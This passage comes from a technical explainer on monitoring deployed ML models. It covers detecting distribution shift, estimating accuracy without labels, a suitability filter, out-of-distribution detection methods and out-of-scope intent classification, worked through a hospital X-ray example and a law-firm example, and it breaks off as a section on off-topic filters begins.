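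A running average also responds late. If the error rate is 9 percent for 20 months and then jumps to 15, the average doesn't exceed 10 percent until the fifth month after the jump, even with perfect measurements. *An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) uses a sliding window instead. Its monitor scores how unusual each input is, then compares the latest 25 or 50 scores with a reference set from the training data. A sudden change soon fills the window. The paper reports an error below 20 percent on more than 90 percent of the streams tested, which contained images, speech or recordings of brain activity. But the monitor measures how unusual the inputs are, so it can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, and each new window is another chance for a false alarm.

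Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by letting another model supply provisional ones. They tested the method partly on language models, with a second language model as the judge, and the law firm could use it in the same way. Suppose the judge finds a serious mistake in 7 percent of 2,000 lease summaries. Lawyers check another 100, chosen at random, and find mistakes in 10 of them, while the judge finds mistakes in only 8 of the same 100 (all these numbers are invented). The estimated error rate is

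7% + (10% − 8%) = 9%

The part in brackets corrects for the judge's tendency to miss mistakes. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad. But a bad judge makes the estimate noisy, and no better than the lawyers' figure alone. Some monitors need no true labels, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the guarantees these monitors offer depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

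### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a hospital has no labels from the new source, it can try to estimate the model's accuracy there from the model's confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to the answer it chooses. The simplest methods return only an estimate, with no alarm or guarantee.

Thresholded confidence works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on labeled held-out images from hospital A and record its confidence in each answer.
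2. Choose a threshold so that the share of images above it equals the accuracy there. The classifier is right on 94 percent of A's images, so the threshold is the confidence that 94 percent of them exceed, say 0.7.
3. Run the classifier on B's unlabeled images and count how many exceed 0.7. If 92 percent of them do, the estimated accuracy at B is 92 percent.

The method works at B even if the classifier gets some images above the threshold wrong, provided it gets an equal number below the threshold right, as it did at A.

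Difference of confidences is even simpler. If the average confidence is 96 percent at A and 93 percent at B (again, invented figures), the tester assumes that accuracy fell by the same 3 points, from 94 to 91 percent.

A third method uses agreement between models. Hospital B has no labels with which to fit the line that links held-out accuracy to accuracy on new data. But it can measure how often two models give the same answer, both on A's images and on its own. The method assumes that agreement follows the same line as accuracy. The tester fits the line to pairs of models and then uses it to convert one model's held-out accuracy into an estimate for the new data. For example, if the pairs give a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.05 on the probit scale, an accuracy of 94 percent at A becomes

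Φ(0.9 × 1.555 − 0.05) ≈ 91%

The hospital would need several models for this, and a supplier usually sells only one.

All three estimates can be badly wrong if the classifier is confidently wrong at B. A classifier that relies on A's scanner mark may give every patient at B a pneumonia probability of 0.02, because B's scans have no mark. Its average confidence is then 98 percent, so both confidence methods would predict high accuracy even though it misses every ill patient.

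### How well the estimates work

Yu and colleagues built ODP-Bench to compare ten such methods under the same conditions. It has 1,444 trained models and 29 data sets that differ from the models' training data. For each data set, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies. The correlation is 1 if the method puts all the models in the right order, near 0 if the order is no better than random, and −1 if it is exactly reversed. They count a method as effective on a data set if the correlation is above 0.7.

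| New data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, same procedure) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
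| Tumor slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of one group of patients | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

On average, six of the ten methods were effective on the four artificially corrupted data sets, compared with about three on the other 25. Among the corrupted sets, nine methods were effective on each of the two CIFAR sets, but only two were effective on a smaller version of ImageNet with the strongest corruptions. Earlier papers had mostly tested their methods on corruptions, so a hospital should expect worse results than those papers reported.

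The average over ten methods slightly understates how well the best ones do. Thresholded confidence passed 0.7 on 19 of the 29 data sets and agreement on 20, while difference of confidences passed it on only five. Someone choosing among models for satellite images could reasonably use thresholded confidence. But thresholded confidence and agreement both failed on the two medical data sets, which are the closest to hospital B's problem. Agreement ranked the models for tumor slides in nearly the reverse order, so a hospital that chose the model with the highest estimate would have tended to choose a bad one. This isn't surprising, since accuracy on those slides doesn't follow a line.

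The chest X-rays are an extreme case. The data set comes from a single collection, CheXpert, and the new data are 661 images from the subgroup of ill patients on which earlier models had done worst. Yu and colleagues suggest that spurious cues make models overconfident on such groups. In the earlier collection of portraits, models confidently classify blond men as not blond. When Yu and colleagues divided another data set by category, which created no strong spurious cue, the methods didn't fail in this way.

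Even a high rank correlation would not be enough for hospital B. Suppose three classifiers have true accuracies of 91, 85 and 80 percent at B, and a method estimates 97, 95 and 94 percent. The method ranks them correctly, so the correlation is 1, but all three estimates are above the contract's 90 percent floor and two of the classifiers are below it. ODP-Bench's main results concern choosing among models, while hospital B has one model and needs to know whether it meets the floor.

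### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns an estimate of accuracy into a decision of that kind. The hospital chooses a margin m, the largest drop in accuracy it will accept. Here m is 4 points, because the contract's floor is 4 points below A's 94 percent. The filter then compares the estimates for the two hospitals and returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive".

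The filter's first part is a correctness estimator, which gives every image a probability that the classifier is right about it. Its inputs are 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as the confidence in the chosen answer, the gap between the two most likely answers and the overall uncertainty. The supplier fits a logistic regression to these signals on labeled images from hospital A:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·s + b)))

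Here s is the list of signals, and training determines the weights w and the constant b. The images used for this training must be separate from both the classifier's training images and the later test images. If the estimator is well calibrated, its average output over a set of images is close to the classifier's accuracy on them. More complex estimators did no better.

The second part is a non-inferiority test, a kind of test that medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. An ordinary two-sample test assumes that nothing has changed until the data prove otherwise, so a small sample tends to produce a reassuring result. A non-inferiority test assumes that the classifier is too inaccurate at B until the data prove otherwise. The test statistic is

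t = (mean at B + m − mean at A) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where the means and standard deviations s are those of the estimated probabilities, and n is the number of images. If t exceeds about 1.64, the filter returns "suitable", with at most a 5 percent chance of doing so wrongly if the estimates are right on average. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", because the classifier may be unsuitable or the sample may just be too small.

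### Why the filter needs calibration on the new data

The 5 percent limit applies to the estimated probabilities, but the hospital cares about actual accuracy. If the estimator is 5 points too optimistic about B's images, the test can confirm that the average estimate is high enough even though the accuracy is too low. Pouget and colleagues show that the limit carries over to accuracy only if the hospital knows how far the average estimate is from the truth on both sets of data. Without that information about B, the filter guarantees nothing about accuracy. Testing more unlabeled images doesn't help, because it makes the average estimate more precise without correcting its error.

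If the new patients are a subgroup of the original ones, however, the supplier could calibrate the estimator separately for every subgroup it can identify in A's data. This might suit a clinic that sees only hospital A's older patients, but hospital B has different scanners, so its images are not a subgroup of A's.

For other cases, Pouget and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample of the new data from time to time and correcting the margin. If Δ is the average estimate minus the actual accuracy, the corrected margin is

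m′ = m + Δ_A − Δ_B

An estimator that overestimates performance at B therefore makes the test stricter. If it overestimates performance at both hospitals by the same amount, it needs no correction, because the test uses only the difference between them.

### The filter on WILDS data

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three data sets from WILDS. They set the margin at zero, so the right answer was "suitable" only if the classifier was at least as accurate on the new data as on the test data. They also left out the correction, because users often have no labels.

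| Data | Right decisions | Wrongly accepted, of those it should not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, new years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments, groups within the original data | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The satellite result is a little less impressive than it looks. The classifier was less accurate on the new images in nearly three-quarters of those tests, so a filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have been right almost that often. Better evidence is that the filter never returned "suitable" in the tests where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, which were about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000.

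That record depends partly on the zero margin. On the satellite images, the estimator often overestimated accuracy on new data, and its error tended to grow as accuracy fell, though by less than the fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls by 6 points and the estimate falls by only 2, a filter with no margin will still detect the drop, given enough images, but a filter with a margin of 4 points could easily accept the classifier. When Pouget and colleagues used a margin of 5 points without calibrating on the new data, they saw more wrong acceptances.

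How well a filter works also depends on which signals it uses. One that used only the spread of the classifier's raw scores accepted 81 percent of the new satellite sets it should have rejected. Another that used only the highest raw score did about as well as one that used all 12 signals. A hospital can't tell which signals will fail on its own images until it has some labels.

### The calculation for hospital B

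Suppose the filter runs on 2,000 images from each hospital, and the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15 in both sets. They average 94 percent at A, which matches the accuracy there, and 93 percent at B. On these figures the classifier has lost only 1 point. It would easily pass at the original margin of 4 points, with a statistic of about 6.3.

However, the 400 labeled images put the accuracy at B at 91 percent. The estimator is therefore 2 points too optimistic about B's images, and the corrected margin is

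m′ = 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 points

The statistic becomes

t = (0.93 + 0.02 − 0.94) / √(0.15²/2,000 + 0.15²/2,000) ≈ 2.1

This is still above 1.64, so the classifier passes. The estimated drop is 1 point, which is within the corrected margin of 2 points.

But the statistic treats the correction as exact, even though it comes from only 400 labelled images. The standard error of a measured accuracy of 91 percent is √(0.91 × 0.09/400), or about 1.4 points, and the correction is about equally uncertain, or somewhat less so if the estimator is good at recognizing which answers are wrong. If the true accuracy at B is 89.5 percent, which is plausible given these labels, the correction should have been 3.5 points and the classifier should have failed. Including the correction's uncertainty in the denominator lowers the statistic to about 0.7, well short of a pass.

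The correction replaces the filter's estimate for B with the accuracy from the labels, so the thousands of images the filter added don't strengthen the evidence. The 1-point margin is the same gap between 91 and 90 percent that the 400 labels couldn't establish on their own. Making the correction precise enough would take thousands more labels, and with that many, the hospital could test the accuracy directly.

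The filter also doesn't cover all of hospital B's contract. Pouget and colleagues designed it for covariate shift and warn that it doesn't address label shift, so a winter rise in pneumonia could make its result wrong. It estimates only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the classifier misses more women than men.

Hospital B could still check the average estimate on each month's images between rounds of labeling. If it stays close to 93 percent, the hospital has no new reason for concern, though a confidently wrong classifier would give the same result. If it falls to 89 percent, the radiologists should label a new random sample without waiting for the next scheduled test.

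## Detecting single inputs unlike the training data

Comparing batches of images can show that hospital B's X-rays differ from hospital A's, but it can't show which images the classifier will get wrong. In an otherwise normal week, someone may upload a knee X-ray, or a child's chest X-ray even though hospital B's contract covers only adults. To catch these cases, the hospital needs a detector that examines each input separately.

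### Scoring and flagging

Most detectors work in the same way:

1. The developer chooses a score, a number that should differ between familiar and foreign inputs. (A foreign input is one from another source or of another kind than the training data.)
2. She calculates the score for held-out images from hospital A and sets a threshold that 95 percent of them stay within.
3. In use, the detector flags any image whose score falls beyond the threshold.

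The developer needs no foreign images to set the threshold, but the detector will flag about 5 percent of familiar images by design.

The most common detection scores use numbers the classifier already produces. Its second-to-last layer summarizes an image as a list of numbers h, called features. The last layer turns the features into a raw score z_k for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

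| Score | Formula | Sign of a foreign input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_k | Low value |
| Energy | −ln Σ e^(z_k) | High value |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | High value |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | ‖h − h_(m)‖ | High value |

Suppose an image has a logit of 4 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia. The sum of the exponentials is 54.6 + 2.7 = 57.3, so the maximum softmax probability is 54.6/57.3, or about 0.95, and the energy is −ln 57.3, or about −4.05. An image with logits of 0 and −3 would have the same maximum probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. But its energy would be much higher, about −0.05. The energy score is based on the idea that an image with little evidence for any class should have low logits for all of them.

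To compute the Mahalanobis distance, the developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class and the covariance C, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The distance from an input to the nearest average then gives less weight to features that vary more. For example, if an image is 2 units from the nearest average in each of two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, its squared distance is (2/2)² + (2/0.5)² = 17. The feature that varies less contributes 16 of that.

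The nearest-neighbor distance is the distance from an input to its m-th closest training image, h_(m). It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster. Choosing m greater than 1 prevents one odd training image from making a similar odd input look familiar.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC and by the false positive rate at 95 percent acceptance (FPR@95). FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. "Positive" here means "accepted", so a false positive is an accepted foreign input, not a false alarm. Random guessing gives an FPR@95 of 95 percent.

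A detection score can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR@95. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) tested the energy score on a classifier of small images. Across five standard collections of foreign images, the score's AUROC averaged 0.85, but it still accepted 67 percent of the images at the FPR@95 threshold.

### Why foreign inputs can look familiar

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas can't solve this problem. Distances between features measure whether an image's features are unusual, and scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is uncertain which label to choose, but neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution than the training data.

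Training a classifier encourages only features that help separate its own classes, and those features may not separate the classes from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network that recognized airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for telling the dogs from the familiar images, barely better than chance. The same could happen with a child's X-ray at hospital B, because a classifier trained only on adults doesn't need features that distinguish adults from children.

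To find out how much information the features contain, they ran an oracle test, which uses knowledge that a real detector wouldn't have. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of foreign images. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier on the features of familiar and foreign images, labeled by origin, and tested it on new images. On the harder collections, even this classifier couldn't clearly separate familiar images from foreign ones. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier could find patterns that a linear one misses. But the linear classifier still had a large advantage over any detector that has never been given a foreign image.

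They also found that irrelevant features make the Mahalanobis distance less effective. When they used the foreign images to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse on the others. A developer who doesn't know what foreign images to expect therefore can't know which features to keep.

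A detector based on the classifier's uncertainty about the label can flag familiar inputs and accept unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose, even though the photographs are familiar. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labeled dogs as trucks. At hospital B, such a detector might flag an adult's X-ray because the diagnosis is borderline, but accept a knee X-ray because the classifier is confident.

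Li and colleagues measured the FPR@95 of four logit scores for 14 image models on three collections of foreign images. On average, each score accepted more than 60 percent of the foreign images. The rate varied considerably by model. On ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are absent from ImageNet's standard 1,000, the maximum softmax probability accepted 83 percent of the foreign images with a small network and 56 percent with the largest model.

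They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96 percent accurate on familiar sentence pairs. On pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, the four scores had an FPR@95 of 95 to 96 percent, no better than guessing. On a collection based on Wikipedia questions, the FPR@95 was 83 to 88 percent in their detailed results, though the main text reports a higher figure. The SNLI pairs ask for the same kind of judgment as the training pairs, so BART may well have answered many of them correctly. If so, accepting those pairs would mean failing to detect that they came from a different collection, but relying on BART's answers could still be reasonable.

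### Error rates in use

An FPR@95 also doesn't measure what share of a detector's alarms are correct, because that depends on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose hospital B runs a detector on 10,000 images, of which 1 percent are foreign. The detector flags 5 percent of the familiar images and accepts 60 percent of the foreign ones (these numbers are invented, though the 60 percent is close to the averages above). It then flags 495 familiar images and 40 foreign ones, so only about 7 percent of its alarms are correct.

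| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign images | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 alarms, or 7.5 percent, are correct. The detector misses the other 60 foreign images, which make up 0.6 percent of the accepted images, compared with 1 percent without the detector.

Even a detector that caught all 100 foreign images would be right in only 17 percent of its alarms, because familiar images far outnumber foreign ones. Setting the threshold to flag 1 percent of familiar images would reduce the false alarms to 99, but the detector would miss more foreign images. If 10 percent of the images were foreign, the original detector would be right in 47 percent of its alarms. The hospital therefore needs a rough idea of how often foreign images arrive to decide whether the alarms are worth a radiologist's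 time.

### Attempts to improve the scores

The simplest remedy is to combine scores. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax probability on the same scale and added them. This improved detection for some models on a collection of textures, but had no clear advantage on the other two. If the features of unfamiliar and familiar images overlap, the logits can't separate the images either, because the last layer calculates the logits from those features.

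Another remedy, called outlier exposure, is to train the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of foreign images. The developer adds a second term to the loss:

average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on foreign images, with all classes equally likely as the "correct" answer

The constant α sets the weight of the second term. When Li and colleagues tried this on a classifier of small photographs, it improved detection of most kinds of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the foreign photographs used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered images that still belonged to the original classes. Hospital B would have to weigh that loss of accuracy, because its X-rays are also altered images of the original classes.

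A developer can also add a class for "anything else". One network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This approach is most useful when the developer can predict what kinds of foreign input the model will receive and collect examples of them.

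Another approach is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about which model is right, and that this uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow. With unlimited data from hospital A, all the models would agree, but a knee X-ray would still be unlike the training data. They tested a method that varies only a network's last layer, as the alarm from Nguyen and colleagues does. As they added training data, the range of plausible settings for that layer narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single model.

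This objection is less convincing for whole networks than for a last layer. With enough data, the best settings for a last layer can become almost fixed. But unlimited X-rays from hospital A wouldn't determine how a large network responds to an image of a knee. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with similar held-out scores can behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement between models could therefore remain useful even with a lot of data, unless all the models share a shortcut.

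Larger models and more varied training data help, but the largest model in the study, trained on images from across the internet, still had an irreducible error of more than 5 percent on ImageNet-OOD by the oracle test. The best real scores did worse than the oracle at every model size. Some models improved sharply after training on a larger version of ImageNet, but that version contains the classes that were supposed to be new to the model. A model trained on web data may therefore do well only because its training data included images similar to the test images.

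### Likelihood of the input

By Bayes' rule, the evidence that an input came from outside the training distribution depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x | familiar). A generative model of the training inputs estimates only the denominator, so flagging inputs with a low density under that model ignores the numerator.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign values from one with mean 2. The values −2 and 2 have the same density among familiar values, so a density score treats them alike. But −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as foreign, while 2 is about 7 times as likely to be foreign as familiar. Even a perfect estimate of the familiar density gives an AUROC of only about 0.86. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but the developer would need to know where the foreign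 values lie to choose that rule.

The same problem can arise with real images. Deliberately worsening a model of the density of ImageNet features steadily improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD images. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct the textures from noisy copies even though it had never trained on them, so they didn't look unusual by that measure.

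Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods to estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. They acknowledge that what counts as foreign depends on the user. This makes the probability difficult to estimate, because doing so requires assumptions about what foreign inputs look like and how often they arrive.

### Predicting failure instead of origin

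Like a test on batches, a detector of inputs from a new source can respond to harmless shifts. A perfect one would flag all of hospital B's X-rays, even those the classifier gets right. It would be more useful to the hospital to flag the images the classifier is likely to get wrong.

Kozyra and Reinert designed TASTE to respond to a shift only if it affects the model. For an input x, their score is

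r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here f is the model's output. The gradient ∇f describes how the output changes with each part of the input, and Δf describes how quickly that gradient itself changes. The term ∇log p points towards inputs that were more common in training, and a separate generative model has to estimate it. Under mild conditions, r averages zero over the training distribution. For a new distribution q, its average is

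−average of [∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

so a shift affects the average only to the extent that it moves inputs in directions that change the model's output.

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its output is x₂ − x₁. The TASTE score simplifies to x₁ − x₂. If the inputs shift 10 units in the direction where both rise equally, the output doesn't change and the average score stays at zero. If they shift 10 units in the direction where x₁ rises and x₂ falls equally, the average score becomes about 14. A density score would treat the two shifts alike. When Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this task, both its errors and the TASTE score depended strongly on the direction of the shift.

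In a test with handwritten digits, moving the digits around a large blank frame changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the score. Rotating the digits lowered the accuracy and raised the score. Scores based on density didn't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one.

However, a shift can change a model's output without causing errors. In the two-input example, a model that calculated x₂ − x₁ perfectly would make no errors after either shift, yet its average score would rise to 14. A winter rise in pneumonia at hospital B should change the classifier's outputs, so it might raise a false alarm.

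The benchmark results are also mixed. On CIFAR-10, TASTE had the best average AUROC across all the shifts tested, but it was only 0.63, and its average FPR@95 was 82 percent. It did relatively well on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the classifier. On the five standard collections of foreign images, its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.85 for energy. Most of those images have no correct answer among the classifier's classes, so a good predictor of failure should flag them too. Kozyra and Reinert warn that they have no simple test of whether the generative model is accurate enough, and that guarantees about averages don't make the score reliable for a single input.

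Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, include the model's prediction in the score. They work mainly on scientific models that predict quantities, such as tomorrow's humidity across a region. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, then use it to estimate the likelihood of a new input together with the model's prediction:

log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x)

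The first term on the right is high if the input is familiar, and the second is high if the prediction is plausible for that input. So a familiar input can still get a low score if the prediction doesn't fit it. They call the result a certificate, but unlike Shen's behavior certificates, it is a number for a single prediction.

To explain why this number should be related to the error, they begin with a model whose average loss ε is very small. They derive an approximate limit for most pairs,

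loss ≤ ε^α / p(x, y_pred)

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.0001 and α is 0.5, the limit is 0.01 where the density is 1, but 1 where the density is 0.01. The argument says this should hold for about 99 percent of pairs from the training distribution. Foreign pairs don't come from that distribution, so they could all be exceptions. Raonić and colleagues call the relation heuristic, and the case for the method rests on their experiments.

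In one experiment, they trained a model to forecast humidity over South America and tested it there and on three other regions. Its errors were moderate over Australia and Oceania and large over Africa and Asia, and the certificate was lower where the errors were larger. They counted an alarm as correct if the prediction had a large error, whichever region it came from. By that standard, the AUROC was 0.99.

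They also reached 0.99 on a mixture of fluid-flow problems, where the likelihood of the input alone failed because the problems with the most familiar inputs still had large errors. This agrees with Li and colleagues' case against input density, but suggests that a generative model can be more useful when it also takes the prediction into account.

The evidence is weaker for medical images. A model trained to outline one type of brain tumor in one kind of MRI scan was tested on another kind of scan, another type of tumor and slices from a different angle. The AUROC for detecting large errors was 0.81, and the threshold misclassified 26 percent of the cases. The test included only ten patients with each type of tumor.

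In the hospital B example, the diffusion model would learn which diagnoses go with which X-rays. If the classifier labeled a cloudy lung healthy because the scanner mark was missing, the diffusion model might give that X-ray and diagnosis a low score. But it would also have trained on hospital A's images, so it could have learned the same shortcut.

### Shifts to reject and shifts to handle

When an input is unusual, a hospital can set the model's answer aside or use a model that still gives the right answer. These aims can conflict, as outlier exposure shows. Developers often design classifiers so that harmless changes, such as moving an object across a picture, don't affect the output. Li and colleagues point out that this makes the output a poor way to detect those changes. They suggest that users often want a model to handle noisy images or images from another hospital.

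Some researchers argue that models should handle every covariate shift, so detectors need to flag only new classes. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider this unsuitable for high-risk uses, because a shift can hide the evidence needed for a diagnosis without changing which diagnosis is correct. If a large metal implant covered the cloudy part of a lung in an image, the patient would still have pneumonia, but nobody could tell from that image. The classifier might give the right answer by chance, but Anthony and colleagues argue that this wouldn't make its prediction trustworthy.

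Both positions are reasonable for different images. Hospital B should want the classifier to handle slightly darker scans, because rejecting them would mean rejecting most of its patients' scans. But it should want a detector to reject scans in which something covers the lungs. Many cases fall in between, and Anthony and colleagues accept that there is no universal boundary. In their tests on photographs of skin lesions, purple ink on the skin lowered a classifier's accuracy by about 20 points. Rejecting every photograph with purple ink would still discard many correct answers, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

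### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony and colleagues also found that a detector's performance can depend on an irrelevant property of the foreign object. Most of the 40 detection methods they tested were better at detecting foreign objects that resembled the part of the image the classifier relied on. For example, when the classifier examined reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5 percent higher for red ink than for black. They named the effect after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

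A chest X-ray experiment supports this explanation. Researchers trained classifiers to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright in X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, the distance detected dark squares better. The researchers had deliberately changed the heart's appearance, so differences between collections of images can't explain the reversal.

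On the skin photographs, when the object's color differed from the lesion's, the average AUROC fell by 7.1 points for methods based on features and 1.5 points for methods based on confidence. Even so, the best feature method outperformed the best confidence method on colored charts placed next to the lesion, with an AUROC of about 0.96 for dissimilar colors, compared with about 0.77. These figures are optimistic because Anthony and colleagues chose each method's settings using its results on the foreign images. The comparison of ink colors also includes only 22 photographs with red ink, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The charts provide stronger evidence, with hundreds of photographs and a further test in which the researchers digitally swapped the colors.

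One possible cause is that the formula for the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the features already vary a lot, and color varied mainly along those directions. The researchers used the charts to identify five color-sensitive directions, and removing these from the features narrowed the gap between ink colors for several methods. Varying the colors at random during training was less reliable, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

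Hospital B should therefore test a detector on several kinds of foreign image, since good results with bright metal implants may not carry over to dark artifacts. The hospital may not need a learned detector for the cases it can foresee. X-ray files usually record the body part and the patient's age, so ordinary software can reject most X-rays of knees and children before the classifier runs. To catch those with missing or wrong records, the hospital could collect examples of such X-rays and train a separate model to recognize them. The scores in this section would then be needed only for images that nobody foresaw, and the hospital couldn't measure how many of those the scores miss because it has no examples of them.

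## Detecting requests outside the intended task

A knee X-ray looks different from a chest X-ray, so a detector might catch it by its appearance. But a request to a language model can look ordinary and still ask for something the system wasn't meant to do. If someone asks the law firm's lease summarizer for a dinner recipe, the model has probably trained on thousands of similar requests, so a detector of unusual inputs would have no basis for flagging it. The detector would be more likely to flag a lease in archaic English, even though summarizing leases is the system's job. To classify both requests correctly, a detector needs information about the system's intended task.

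### Out-of-scope intents

Many customer-service assistants work from a fixed list of intents, the things a user might want, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. A classifier assigns each message to an intent, and ordinary software then carries out the matching action. If the list has no "none of these" option, the classifier assigns even unrelated messages to a listed intent, so a customer who asks about football scores may receive her account balance.

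*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection, now known as CLINC150, to measure this problem. Paid online workers wrote 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents in 10 areas, such as banking and travel. Another 1,200 requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", match none of the intents. Some of these were failed attempts to write for a listed intent, and the rest came from prompts about other topics. Only about 69 percent of the requests that workers wrote for those prompts were really out of scope, so collecting out-of-scope requests took expert care. They have the same style as the in-scope requests, so a classifier can't use style to reject them.

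The researchers tried adding a 151st class for out-of-scope requests and rejecting any request on which the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) repeated the test with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. Haiku received the list of intents and permission to answer "out of scope", but no training examples. In the table, recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system recognized.

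| Year | Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT, extra class with 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| 2019 | BERT, confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| 2019 | BERT, extra class with 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| 2026 | RoBERTa, extra class with 250 examples | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, list of intents only | 89.2% | 85.6% |

Haiku detected far more of the out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also rejected more valid ones. The published figures imply that it misclassified about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope test requests as out of scope, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa. If one in a hundred requests to a bank were out of scope, Haiku would reject about four valid requests for each invalid one it caught. Larson and colleagues consider this the less serious mistake, because the customer sees a message about what the system can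 do and tries again, whereas a wrongly accepted request gets a completely wrong response. That reasoning is more convincing for a customer checking a balance than for one who urgently needs to report a stolen card.

A language model also adapts more easily when the scope changes. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa classifier trained for the first app scored zero on the second, because it could only give the first app's labels. Haiku scored about 94 percent on both when given each app's list of intents. Rodrigues and Vas tested only one language model, and Rodrigues works for a company that sells voice assistants. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found instead that BERT-based classifiers detected out-of-scope messages best in conversations between several people. The language models improved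 when the researchers shortened the list of intents, so a long list may be part of the difficulty.

The two kinds of system can also work together. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a lightweight classifier handles the messages it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a language model, which chooses between the classifier's top few candidates and "out of scope". The language model therefore has only a short list of options, but it never receives messages that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence.

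### Filters built from a description of the task

Developers who build a product on a general-purpose language model often define its task in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, rather than in a list of intents. The prompt might describe the product as an assistant for questions about health policy. An off-topic filter compares each user's message with that description. Developers usually need the filter before launch, when they have no real messages to train it on.

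Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, solved this with synthetic examples:

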